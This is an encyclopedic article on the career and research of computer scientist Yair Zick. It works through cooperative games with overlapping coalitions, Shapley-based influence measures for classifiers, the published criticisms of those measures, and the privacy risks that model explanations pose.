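# Yair Zick: from cooperative game theory to explainable and fair algorithms

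## Career, collaborators and public statements

Yair Zick is a computer scientist who works on game theory, the fair division of resources and ways to explain algorithmic decisions. Since 2024 he has been an associate professor in the Manning College of Information and Computer Sciences at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he heads the Fair and Explainable Decision Making (FED) lab. Its members study the theory of fair allocation and how to explain algorithmic decisions correctly, and they redesign allocation mechanisms to make them provably fair and efficient.

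Much of this work goes back to the question of how much each participant accounts for in a joint result. The question comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing what a group earns together. Zick first studied it for agents splitting money. He and his collaborators later asked it about the inputs of a decision program, such as how much an applicant's income accounts for a refused loan.

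### Jerusalem and Singapore, to 2014

Zick took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in Amirim, an honours programme that leaned towards the arts and social sciences. On his homepage, he credits the programme with teaching him to write clearly. In 2010 he took up a Singaporean state scholarship for a doctorate in mathematics at Nanyang Technological University, which he finished in 2014.

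His adviser there was Edith Elkind, who works on the computational side of game theory and voting. His first research paper, written with her, won the best student paper award at the 2011 AAMAS conference, the main meeting on multi-agent systems. His dissertation, *Arbitration, Fairness and Stability* (2014), mainly studied games in which one agent can work in several coalitions at once, and it won the Victor Lesser award for the best doctoral thesis in the same field. He regularly wrote on that subject with Elkind and Evangelos Markakis. ML Anthology's *Zick, Yair*, a bibliography of his machine learning and AI papers, also lists Alexander Skopalik, Reshef Meir and Jeffrey Rosenschein as co-authors from these years.

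### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

As a doctoral student, Zick started from a classic model, which he set out in *Stability and Arbitration in Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*. The model has a set of agents N = {1, …, n} and a function v that gives each group S of agents a number v(S), the amount the group can earn by working together. The agents split into separate groups, and each group divides its earnings among its members. The model assumes that earnings, like money, can be shared in any proportion.

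Suppose Ana can earn 10 alone, Ben can earn 30 alone, and together they can earn 60. Then v({Ana}) = 10, v({Ben}) = 30 and v({Ana, Ben}) = 60. Ana will refuse less than 10 and Ben less than 30, so they could agree to any split of the 60 that gives Ana between 10 and 30. Game theorists call this set of splits the core, because no agent or group can gain by walking away from them.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to pick a single division. He imagined the agents arriving one at a time, with each paid the amount by which their arrival raises the group's earnings. If Ana arrives first she adds 10, and Ben then adds 50. If Ben arrives first he adds 30, and Ana also adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives Ana (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and Ben (50 + 30)/2 = 40. Paying each agent what they could earn alone and splitting the surplus of 20 from cooperation equally gives the same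 answer.

For n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first bracket is the share of all n! arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two agents it equals 1/2 for both possible groups, which is the plain average above.

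One of Zick's early papers, with Skopalik and Elkind, concerned weighted voting games, where a group earns 1 if its members' combined weight reaches a quota and 0 otherwise. In these games, a voter's weight is a poor guide to that voter's power, as measured by the Shapley value, because changing the quota can change the power even when the weights stay the same. Suppose two voters have weights 3 and 2. With a quota of 4 they need each other, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the quota drops to 3, the heavier voter can win alone, and the values become 1 and 0. If it drops to 2, either voter can win alone, and the values return to 1/2 each.

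The usual defence of this average over other rules is a uniqueness proof. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that divides all of the joint earnings, pays two agents the same if they add the same amount to every group, and never pays an agent less in one game than in another if the agent's contributions are at least as large in the first. The value is hard to compute when there are many agents, because the sum runs over groups and thirty agents already form more than a billion of them. Both the uniqueness argument and the computational difficulty also apply when the "agents" are the inputs of an algorithm.

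### Pittsburgh, Singapore again and Amherst

Zick spent the next two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Yair Zick to join the National University of Singapore* (Procaccia, 2016), he arrived in April 2014 and was jointly hosted by Anupam Datta, who works on privacy and accountability in software, and Ariel Procaccia, who works on fair division and voting. His doctoral work was mostly about the mathematical foundations of game theory, but the postdoc shaped his later research, which is divided between his hosts' two fields.

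In 2015 Zick, Ariel Procaccia, Anupam Datta and Amit Datta published a paper that used cooperative game theory to measure how much each input influences a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Zick, Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen followed it in 2016 with Quantitative Input Influence, a more robust family of such measures. Zick's paper with Procaccia, Kobi Gal and Moshe Mash on splitting rent among flatmates won the best paper award at the 2016 ACM conference on economics and computation. He also worked with Procaccia and Maria-Florina Balcan on cooperative games whose earnings are not known in advance.

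He returned to Singapore in the summer of 2016 as an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), and stayed until 2020. His group there worked on two fairly distinct topics. Jakub Sliwinski, a research assistant, and Martin Strobel, a doctoral student, worked with him on influence measures. Nawal Benabbou and Mithun Chakraborty, both postdoctoral researchers, worked on allocating housing and other indivisible goods, partly with Ayumi Igarashi, who visited the group. Neel Patel, a research assistant, worked on both topics. Zick also led a project with his NUS colleague Reza Shokri, a specialist in machine learning privacy. AI Singapore's *PAT-AI* describes the project as a search for explanations that do not leak users' private data. When Zick left, Strobel stayed at NUS and continued his doctorate with Shokri.

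Before Zick moved to Amherst in September 2020, UMass CICS's *New Faculty* described his main interest as how explanations interact with differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's record can barely change an algorithm's output. The college's current profile, *Yair Zick*, puts computational game theory and fair division at the core of his interests, with trustworthy machine learning alongside them. His recent papers and funding fit the newer description. In the 2024–25 academic year, he won a five-year, $600,000 CAREER grant from the US National Science Foundation for research on large-scale resource allocation (UMass Amherst, *CNS Faculty Members Among UMass NSF CAREER Award Recipients*, 2025).

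The student most closely tied to that shift is Vignesh Viswanathan, who joined in 2020 and expects to graduate in spring 2027. His page lists papers with Zick on dividing goods when people's preferences have a simple structure, several of them also with Cyrus Cousins, a postdoctoral researcher in the lab from 2022 to 2024. Justin Payan, who completed his doctorate in 2024, worked on assigning reviewers to papers. Besides Viswanathan, the lab lists Elita Lobo, Nicholas Perello and Paula Navarrete Diaz as current doctoral students.

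Zick continued his work on explanations with new collaborators. In 2025, he, Tanya Chowdhury and James Allan published a version of the Shapley value for search rankings. In a 2026 paper, the three and Atharva Nijasure looked for coalitions among the neurons of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### What he has argued in public

In February 2018 Zick wrote a short essay on AI ethics for his department's website (NUS Computing, *Assistant Professor Yair Zick*, 2018). He was responding to a newspaper report about universities adding ethics courses to computer science degrees, at a time when Singapore was spending heavily on AI. He argued that programs that learn from data often become so complex that their own designers would struggle to explain their behaviour, and he gave three reasons to worry about this. Lawmakers, experts and the public cannot easily hold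 an opaque algorithm or its designers to account. When the algorithm goes wrong, it is hard to establish what happened, and the fault may go unnoticed for a long time. Both problems make it hard to tell whether the algorithm treats people fairly.

Zick wrote that he did not believe questions of AI and ethics have a single correct answer, especially in a place changing as fast as Singapore. He proposed no rule or law, but he firmly asserted that researchers have a duty to keep the public and its representatives informed about the risks of AI as well as its benefits.

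Three years later, Zick (2021) restated this position for an academic audience in *Towards Fair and Transparent Algorithmic Systems*, an overview of his research for the IJCAI artificial intelligence conference. He used an example to show how unfairness can go unnoticed. A university's course allocation system might give excellent schedules to 99% of students and random classes to the other 1%, say the exchange students. The system would look very accurate when measured over all students, but the average would not show who the 1% were, or that they were the same people every time.

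His remedy, which Shapley and Young also used, is to write down the properties a fair or well-explained decision should have, then look for the methods that provably have them. Zick argued that this also lets more people take part in the debate, because an algorithm's guarantees are often easy to state even though it may depend on mathematics that few people know. Most people understand from a very young age what it means to envy someone else's share, and nobody needs training to agree that an explanation should not assign 10% of the responsibility to income before anyone has looked at the data.

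Zick's view in the 2018 essay that there is no single correct answer is compatible with the proofs he later advertised, which single out one method. The proofs hold only if certain properties, or axioms, are accepted, and people may reasonably reject them. Zick's 2015 influence measure satisfied its axioms, but they turned out to be too restrictive, and on richer datasets the measure could not attribute influence to any input. A uniqueness proof does not prevent this, which is a good reason to test such methods on data as well.

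Part of the overview concerns whether people behave as the theory of fair division would suggest. In experiments with Yoram Bachrach, Gal and Mash, each player had a weight, and players had to form a coalition with a total weight of at least 10. A coalition that did so earned 100 points if its members could agree on how to split them. Players took turns proposing coalitions and splits until they agreed or ran out of rounds. The researchers used early games to train a computer player that based its proposals on ideas from cooperative game theory, and it consistently out-negotiated the humans. A later experiment offered several tasks at once, such as one that needed a weight of 5 and paid 40 and another that needed 10 and paid 100. In a large share of those games, people bargained their way to roughly fair splits without any such help. The stakes were small and the games followed laboratory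 rules, so the results are better evidence of bargaining instincts than of how people would receive an algorithm's decision on their housing or their courses.

The overview also takes up the practical objection that nobody knows the function v. Balcan, Procaccia and Zick learned a division directly from examples, without first estimating v. Zick saw that v may be too complex to estimate, and that a division that is fair for the estimate may be far from fair in the real game. Roughly, they look for payments that give every group in the sample at least what that group earned. With enough samples, a new group drawn in the same way will rarely be able to do better alone, so the division is mostly in the core. This can work even when estimating v fails, because a division among 20 agents consists of 20 numbers, while v has a value for each of more than a million groups. The guarantee is weaker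 than the true core, since a group of a kind that seldom appears in the data may still do better by leaving.

In an August 2022 talk at NUS, *A Simple Vision For Fair Division*, Zick argued that fair division algorithms should not only offer simple guarantees but also be easy for non-experts to implement and understand, at least in real applications such as assigning course seats or reviewers. The hard mathematics is then in preparing the problem and proving that the simple procedure works.

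His remarks to a general audience have been brief. In July 2023 he and his colleague Bev Woolf discussed the need for AI regulation on the local television channel Western Mass News. UMass Amherst's *News & Events* quotes him as saying that, whatever field people work in, some understanding of how AI systems work is "basic knowledge nowadays that you really got to have". He thus expects the public to learn about AI, in addition to the duty of researchers to inform them, described in 2018.

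In autumn 2024 he organised a week-long research seminar on fair division at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, with Ruta Mehta and Markakis, his co-author from the doctoral years. According to their report, *Fair Division*, he taught the tutorial on course allocation and again argued for simple procedures in which students pick in sequence. This time he had survey responses from more than 1,000 UMass students to test the procedures.

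## Cooperative games in which agents join several coalitions

In a classic cooperative game, each agent belongs to one group at a time. But people and firms often split their time or money among several joint projects, and Georgios Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues modelled this in *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2010). In their model, an agent may quit one project and stay in another, so whether quitting benefits it depends on how the remaining partners react. Zick studied this problem, which became the centre of his award-winning 2014 thesis, *Arbitration, Fairness and Stability*.

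Zick, Markakis and Elkind (2014), in *Arbitration and Stability in Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, give the example of a vendor with 3 tons of sugar who has agreed to sell 1 ton to one buyer for $500 and 2 tons to another for $900. A third buyer then offers $700 for a single ton. Dropping the first buyer earns the vendor an extra $200 if the second buyer does not mind. If the second buyer hears about it and cancels, the vendor loses a $900 sale to gain that $200.

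### Coalitions, outcomes and the core

A coalition in this model is a list c = (c₁, …, cₙ), where cᵢ is the share of agent i's resources, from 0 to 1, that goes into one project. The project earns v(c). Agents can form as many coalitions as they like, including the same one twice, as long as no agent's shares add up to more than 1. Suppose two researchers can put all their time into one long paper worth $100,000, or half their time into each of two shorter papers worth $70,000 apiece. They earn more from the two shorter papers, which are two copies of the coalition (0.5, 0.5).

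An outcome consists of the coalitions that the agents form and a division of each coalition's earnings. Agents who put nothing into a project receive nothing from it, and each agent must receive at least as much in total as it could earn alone. The core is defined as before, except that deviating now means withdrawing some or all of one's resources and using them differently. In the simplest version, deviators expect nothing more from anyone outside their group. An outcome is then in the core if every group S receives at least v*(S), the most that S can earn by dividing its own resources among projects.

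Letting agents split their resources can make a game stable or unstable. Chalkiadakis and colleagues showed both with threshold task games, in which each agent has a weight and any team that puts in enough weight completes a task for a fixed payoff. Suppose three agents have weight 2 each, and a task needs weight 3 and pays 1. If each agent can join only one team, they can complete only one task. Two agents can always cut out a third who receives part of the payoff, so no division of it is stable. If teams can overlap, one agent can split its weight between two teams, one with each of the others. The three agents then complete two tasks, and a payoff of 2/3 each is stable.

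Now let the weights be 9, 1 and 1, with one type of task that needs weight 8 and pays 100, and another that needs weight 2 and pays 1. Without overlap, the large agent does the big task, the small agents share the 1, and nobody can do better. With overlap, the large agent can also use its spare unit, so any two of the three agents can earn the extra 1. Whoever gets too little of it can offer another agent a better deal, so the core is empty.

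### Arbitration functions

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have two units of time each. Any two of them earn 10 together if each puts in one unit, a unit used alone earns 5, and nothing else earns anything. Each pair runs one project and splits the 10 unevenly. Ana takes 6 and Ben 4 from their project, Ben takes 6 and Carla 4 from theirs, and Carla takes 6 and Ana 4 from theirs. Each person receives 10 in total.

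If deviators lose all their income from shared projects, no group gains by leaving. A unit earns at most 5 on average, so nobody's two units can bring in more than the present 10. But if Ben keeps working with Ana after she quits only the project with Carla, she gives up 4, earns 5 with the freed unit and keeps her 6 from Ben, for a total of 11.

In their 2011 paper, Zick and Elkind proposed the arbitration function as a general way to describe such reactions. The function takes the current outcome, the deviating group and what the group withdraws from each project, and returns the amount that the group will still receive from each project it shares with others. A negative amount represents a fine. The main requirement is that a group never receives less for withdrawing less.

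The conservative rule gives deviators nothing from any shared project. Under the refined rule, they keep their full pay from every project they leave untouched and lose all their pay from the others. The optimistic rule also lets them withdraw part of their resources from a project and receive whatever it still earns after their partners get their original pay. These three rules come from the 2010 model. Zick, Markakis and Elkind added the sensitive rule, which falls between the conservative and refined rules. Partners whom the deviators hurt in one project stop paying them in every project, but unaffected partners keep paying them.

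Ana also gains under the sensitive rule, because Ben has no part in the project she quits. The result changes if Ana and Ben are the only agents and share two projects, one split 6 to 4 in her favour and the other 6 to 4 in his. Under the refined rule she can quit the project that pays her 4 and again get 11. Under the sensitive rule Ben would then refuse to pay her in the other project too, so the best she can do is leave both and earn 10 alone.

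An example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues shows how an agent can gain by partly withdrawing from a coalition. Two companies have weights 4 and 6. A project earns 15 if it receives a total weight of 5, and 10 if it receives 4. The companies run two projects and each puts half its weight into each, so each project earns 15. The large company receives 12 from one project and 3 from the other. It cannot gain by quitting just one, since the 3 units it frees are too few for a new project. But it can cut its contribution to the project that pays it 12 from 3 units to 2. That project then earns 10, of which the small company keeps its original 3 and the large company takes 7. If the large company also quits the other project, it has 4 free units, which earn another 10. Its total rises from 15 to 17.

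The most that the deviator can have in each example is as follows:

| | Ana, with Ben and Carla | Ana, with Ben only | The large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deviating | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Conservative rule | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Sensitive rule | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Refined rule | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Optimistic rule | 11 | 11 | 17 |

More lenient rules make deviation more tempting, so fewer outcomes are stable. The optimistic core lies inside the refined core, which lies inside the sensitive core, which lies inside the conservative core.

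Splitting every project evenly removes Ana's gain. Each of her units then brings her 5, which is what it would earn alone, and the outcome is stable even under the optimistic rule. Everyone's total is still 10, but it now comes equally from both projects. Zick, Markakis and Elkind noticed the same pattern in an example where one agent works on three projects and needs 4 in total. The whole 4 can come from one project under the conservative rule, but under the refined rule the agent must receive at least 2, 1 and 1 from the three projects, which is what its resources in each would earn alone.

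### When a stable outcome exists

A deviation counts only if every member of the group gains. This is awkward to check, because deviators can share money only within projects they have in common. Zick, Markakis and Elkind proved that comparing totals is enough, because an outcome is in the core for a given arbitration function exactly when no group can increase its total payoff by deviating.

When a group can earn a higher total, the agents who leave may be only part of that group. Suppose any two or three agents who work together earn 6 in total, one agent alone earns 1, and three agents working together receive 2 each. The three could earn 7 by splitting into a pair and a single agent, but the single agent would drop from 2 to 1. The pair can still leave and take 3 each. The general proof also relies on a smaller group leaving. It uses a division of the larger total in which the losers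 lose as little as possible and, subject to that, there are as many winners as possible. If a winner received money from a project shared with a non-winner, the winner could hand over a little of it and improve the division. The winners therefore receive money only from projects that include no non-winners, so they can deviate without the others.

The same paper shows that overlap adds little under the conservative rule. The ordinary cooperative game in which each group S has the value v*(S) has a core exactly when the overlapping game has a conservative core. So the new model is most useful where people can leave one project without their other partners cutting them off.

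For the refined rule, the authors proved that a stable outcome exists whenever scaling every contribution by some factor scales the best possible earnings by the same factor. Their claim that this also holds for increasing returns, where doubling the contributions more than doubles the earnings, is false. Suppose there are three agents, and any two can together earn the square of the smaller share either puts in. At best, two agents commit everything and earn 1. At least one of them receives no more than half and can get a better offer from the agent left out, so the core is empty.

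A game can also be stable under one rule and have no stable outcome under a more lenient one. In an example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues, three agents have 8 units each. A large project needs 6 units from each of them and earns 300, and a small one needs 4 units in total and earns 2. Any two agents have enough spare units for the small project, so however the 2 is split, some pair could earn more by doing that project together. Under the refined rule, the agents can prevent this by putting some spare units into the large project, since anyone who takes a unit back loses their share of the 300. Under the optimistic rule, they can take back units the large project does not need and keep their share, so no outcome is stable.

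### Finding stable outcomes

Chalkiadakis and colleagues also studied how hard it is to check whether an outcome of a threshold task game is stable. If weights can be very large numbers, the check is hard under all three of their rules. This is true even with a single agent, who must solve the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable tasks that fit a given weight. If all the numbers are small, the check becomes easy under the conservative rule. For each total weight, a program computes the most that this weight can earn and the least that any group with this weight now receives, and compares the two.

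The refined check is coNP-complete even with small numbers, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP. It is hard because deviators must choose which projects to abandon. In the proof, they gain only if they find a large enough set of agents and projects in which every agent in the set earns little from every project in it, and finding such a set is a known hard problem. This is a worst-case result, so particular games may still be easy.

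Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions: Charting the Tractability Frontier*, looked for conditions that make these problems manageable. They had published a conference paper on the subject in 2012, and the journal version followed in 2019. In their model, agents contribute whole units, and each agent has at most W_M units. Even finding the most profitable set of projects is NP-complete when each project has at most two members and each agent has at most three units. They therefore also restricted who can work with whom. If a line joins every two agents who can work together, the lines must form a tree, a network without loops.

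The algorithm then works from the tips of the tree inwards. For each agent, and for each number of units the agent might devote to the branch beyond it, the algorithm computes the most that branch can earn. Only that agent connects the branch to the rest of the tree, so the algorithm can then discard the branch's internal details. The running time is polynomial in the number of agents n and in W_M.

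A similar procedure checks whether an outcome is stable, but only if the arbitration function is local, meaning that what deviators receive from a project depends only on what they did to that project. The conservative, refined and optimistic rules are local, but the sensitive rule is not, because a partner hurt in one project retaliates in another. For non-local rules, finding the best deviation can be NP-hard even with two agents.

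The method also works on networks with loops, where its running time is polynomial in n and (W_M)^k. The treewidth k measures how far a network is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree and 2 for a ring such as the one linking Ana, Ben and Carla. With ten units per agent, (W_M)^k is 10 for a tree, 100 for a ring and 100,000 for a network of treewidth 5, so the method suits only sparse networks. The authors conceded that one could call their assumptions "rather unrealistic", and they expected more from finding kinds of games that are always stable.

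They found one such kind, the linear bottleneck game, which places no limit on who works with whom. Each task j needs a fixed set of agents Aⱼ and earns πⱼ times the smallest contribution any of them makes. Examples include sending goods through a network with limited capacity, and trade between buyers and sellers. If agent i has Wᵢ units and cⱼ is the amount each member puts into task j, the best plan solves the linear programme

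maximise Σⱼ πⱼcⱼ, subject to Σ_{j: i ∈ Aⱼ} cⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every agent i and cⱼ ≥ 0.

Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual finds a price γᵢ ≥ 0 for a unit of each agent's resources:

minimise Σᵢ Wᵢγᵢ, subject to Σ_{i ∈ Aⱼ} γᵢ ≥ πⱼ for every task j.

Each agent receives γᵢcⱼ from task j. For every task in the plan, the members' prices add up to πⱼ, so the payments equal the earnings. No group can gain by deviating, because no task earns more than the total price of the units in it. If deviators shrink a shared project, the optimistic rule makes them cover their partners' losses, which cancels any advantage. The outcome is therefore in the optimistic core, and so in the other three cores, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. If Ana, Ben and Carla could scale their projects up and down, they would be playing a linear bottleneck game with a price of 5 per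 unit, which gives the even split.

The guarantee applies only when a team's earnings rise in proportion to its smallest contribution. It does not cover threshold tasks, where a team just short of the required weight earns nothing.

### Where the rule comes from

All these results take the arbitration function as given. Zick, Markakis and Elkind point to contracts that set penalties for withdrawal, and to clients who blacklist a company that breaks an agreement. A written contract may specify the rule, but without one the modeller has to guess it. *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games for Emerging Communication Networks* (2015) adopts the optimistic core because it is easier to compute, which is a practical reason but not evidence that partners in such networks would react as generously as it assumes.

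According to the survey *Arbitration and stability in cooperative games* (2014), the main insight of this work is that deviators must know how the others would react. The model does not cover how they could know this, or whether the others would want to react that way. The second sugar buyer, for example, might threaten to cancel, but would then have to give up a purchase that was presumably worth making.

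When many divisions are stable, the core provides no way to choose among them. Chalkiadakis and colleagues left it to future work to extend the Shapley value to agents who join several coalitions.

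## Measuring which inputs drive an algorithm's decision

One way to measure how much an applicant's income counted in a loan decision is to treat the program's inputs as players in a cooperative game and their joint effect on the decision as their payoff. The analogy is inexact because a player can stay out of a group, but an applicant's income must have some value. An influence measure therefore has to compare the actual income with an alternative. Zick and his collaborators have tried several sources for that alternative, and many of the strengths and weaknesses of their measures depend on which source they use.

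### Counting reversed decisions

In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) worked only from a list of cases and the decisions on them. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the names given to inputs and their values, and that gives zero to any input that never changes a decision. Shapley's original proof also used additivity, which requires a player's value in the sum of two games to equal the sum of the player's values in each.

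The authors proved that if all these conditions hold, every influence must be zero. Suppose a program approves only one possible applicant, a woman with a certain income. Since labels do not matter, gender has the same influence in a program that approves only a man with that income. Adding the two programs gives one that approves both people. Gender makes no difference in the combined program, so its influence in each original program must be zero. Every program is a sum of such single-applicant programs, so no input has any influence in any program.

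They replaced additivity with a weaker condition. If the approved cases stay fixed and the refused cases come in two separate batches, the influences measured with each batch add up, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Up to a constant factor, only one measure meets the new set of conditions:

χᵢ = Σ_{a ∈ B} Σ_{b: (a₋ᵢ, b) ∈ B} |v(a₋ᵢ, b) − v(a)|

Here B is the set of cases, v(a) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and (a₋ᵢ, b) is case a with input i changed to b. The measure counts how often two cases in the data differ only in input i but received different decisions.

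Zick and his co-authors tested an extended version of their influence measure on Google's display ads. They simulated 1,200 users with different settings for gender, age and language, and collected 32,451 ads from a BBC news page. Over all ads, language had an influence of 0.141, gender 0.124 and age 0.120, so no setting dominated. The highest influence on a single ad was 0.167, for language on a Spanish-language ad that Google showed only to users who had chosen Spanish. The average influence of language on an ad was 0.033. The researchers called the experiment illustrative, since it mainly confirmed that Google sends Spanish ads to Spanish speakers.

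The test worked because the researchers could create every combination of settings. In ordinary records with many inputs, two people rarely match on all but one. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017) applied the measure to photographs of faces. No two photographs differed in only one pixel, so every pixel's measured influence was zero.

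### Quantitative Input Influence

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) assumed that they could run the program on any inputs. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) starts with a quantity to explain, such as one applicant's chance of approval, the approval rate for women, or the gap between men's and women's rates. The analyst then replaces one input with a random value from the population, keeps the others fixed, and records how much the quantity changes.

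Suppose a moving company's hiring program selects people by how much they can lift, and approves 20% of women. Randomizing the women's gender in the input data leaves that rate unchanged, but randomizing their lifting ability raises it. The program does not use gender, even though gender and hiring are correlated.

Among 19,537 people in the paper's income data, more than half had no single input that influenced their result. QII therefore also randomises sets of inputs. The value v(S) of a set S is the change in the quantity when the analyst randomises all the inputs in S together. The Shapley value then divides the total among the inputs.

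For example, suppose a lender approves anyone with high income or high education, and an applicant has both. In the population, each is high with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Randomising just one input doesn't change the decision, because the other still secures the loan. Randomising both leads to refusal with probability 1/4, when both come out low. So v({income}) = v({education}) = 0, and v({income, education}) = 1/4. In either order, the first input adds 0 and the second adds 1/4, so each has a Shapley influence of 1/8.

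The two influences sum to 1/4, the share of the population that the lender refuses. In general, the influences on a person's decision sum to the share of people who would get the opposite decision. The influences therefore depend on the population as well as the program. If income and education always went together, randomising both would lead to refusal half the time, and each influence would double to 1/4 even though the lender's rule had not changed.

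The authors tested QII on two hypothetical systems. One predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other predicted from a survey of young Americans whether a person had a history of arrests, as a police force might do when deciding whom to visit. They trained each system with and without gender as an input. These are the results for logistic regression, the simplest of their four types of classifier:

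| | Income, with gender | Income, without | Arrests, with gender | Arrests, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of gender with the prediction | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| QII of gender | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

Correlation was almost the same whether or not the program used gender. But a QII of zero does not mean that men and women get equal results, since other inputs can act as proxies for gender. In the income system, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between the sexes by about 0.09, more than randomising sex did (0.07). In the arrest system, randomising drug history widened the gap between races by about 0.08, so hiding that input would have made the predictions less equal.

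The paper also explains individual predictions. The income system classed a 23-year-old man born in Vietnam as a low earner despite capital gains of $14,344. Marital status, relationship and education counted most against him, though he might have suspected his ethnicity. The arrest system flagged a Black man born in 1984 who had no history of drug use or smoking, and the main influences were his race, age and gender.

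The authors estimated the Shapley values from random samples. An individual report took 7 to 9 seconds for three of the classifier types and 42 minutes for the fourth, a support vector machine.

### Explaining one decision from existing records

An outsider often cannot run the program, and QII may test it on impossible people, such as pregnant men in a set of medical records. The measure that Sliwinski and colleagues published in its final form in 2019 needs only existing records and decisions. For a person x, it is

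φ(x) = Σ_{y ≠ x} (y − x) · α(‖y − x‖) · s(x, y),

where s(x, y) is 1 if x and y received the same decision and −1 otherwise, and α is a non-negative weight that depends on the distance between them. If a bank refused an applicant, finding older people whom it also refused strengthens the case that age mattered, and finding older people whom it accepted weakens it.

The authors proved that only measures of this form satisfy their six axioms. This monotonicity is one of the axioms, and another requires that influence average zero when the decisions are random. The theorem does not determine α. Distances also depend on the units, so recording income in cents instead of dollars can change the explanation. In a test on 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces, the measure gave a sensible explanation for one happy face, highlighting a bright mouth with dark corners. It gave no meaningful explanation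 for a tilted face, probably because the data contained few tilted faces.

### Objections to Shapley explanations

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticized QII along with other Shapley-based methods in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argued that treating inputs as players gives explanations mathematical properties that people may not expect, and that fixing this requires causal reasoning. They also compared the methods with research on what people want from an explanation and concluded that the methods fall short. They advised against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning.

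Part of the dispute is over how to choose the random replacement values. If an analyst randomises income but not occupation, the program may have to process a surgeon who earns the minimum wage. Drawing incomes only from similar people avoids this, but it can attribute influence to an input the program never uses, because that input is correlated with one it does use. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2020), Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum argued on causal grounds for drawing values without regard to the other inputs, as QII does when it randomises a single input.

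Another objection is that even exactly computed Shapley values can misrepresent which inputs are relevant to a decision. An input is relevant in this sense if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the remaining inputs are. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that irrelevant inputs can have non-zero Shapley values while relevant ones have zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extended this by proving that for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can rank above a relevant one.

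A small change to the loan example gives an irrelevant input nonzero influence. The lender now approves anyone with high income or no debt, and the applicant has high income and some debt. The applicant's income alone guarantees the loan, so debt is irrelevant. Each input again takes either value with probability 1/2. Randomising debt alone changes nothing, randomising income alone causes refusal half the time, and randomising both causes refusal a quarter of the time. The Shapley influence of income is 3/8 and that of debt is −1/8.

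This result is defensible because debt counted against the applicant, even though it did not decide the case. A value of zero is harder to defend for an input that helps guarantee the decision.

Zick partly accepted the criticism in his later work. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023), Biradar, Izza, Zick and colleagues built scores directly from the minimal sets. In their example, a lender approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three minimal sets: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}.

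The Holler-Packel index counts the sets that contain an input, so all four inputs score 1. The Deegan-Packel index divides the credit for each set among its members, which gives age and purpose 1/2 each and the other two 1 each. The responsibility index uses only the smallest set containing the input and gives the same scores here. All three give zero to irrelevant inputs, such as debt in the example above.

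In tests, these scores exposed biased models built to fool SHAP, a popular Shapley-based method, and LIME, which fits a simple model around the case being explained. However, finding the minimal sets is intractable for most common types of model and requires knowledge of the model's structure. Each index is also the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so someone still has to choose among the lists. The scores also do not resolve the objection of Kumar and colleagues about what people want from an explanation.

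### What explanations reveal about the training data

Influence reports can also leak information about the people in the data. Datta, Sen and Zick added random noise to make QII reports differentially private. Very little noise was usually enough, but for a racial group with only 271 people, it made the disparity measure too inaccurate to be useful 13% of the time.

That noise protects the data used to produce the report. In work related to their AI Singapore project, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) asked in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* whether explanations also expose the model's training data. They tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Half of the records they tested were in it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

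Their main target was the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in each input. Training tends to push the boundary between decisions away from the training records, so small changes to those records have little effect. The attacker therefore guesses that a record was in the training data if its gradient values vary little.

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the gradient attack beat guessing? |
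|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Images, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Images, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack failed on the last two datasets, probably because the models had not memorised their training records. The image models had memorised theirs, but gradients vary so much from one image to the next that they did not reveal which images were in the training set. Integrated gradients and other methods that trace a prediction back through the network leaked somewhat less than plain gradients.

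An attacker who could see the model's error on each record learned nothing more from the explanation. Explanations therefore add the most risk when a service releases only a decision and its explanation.

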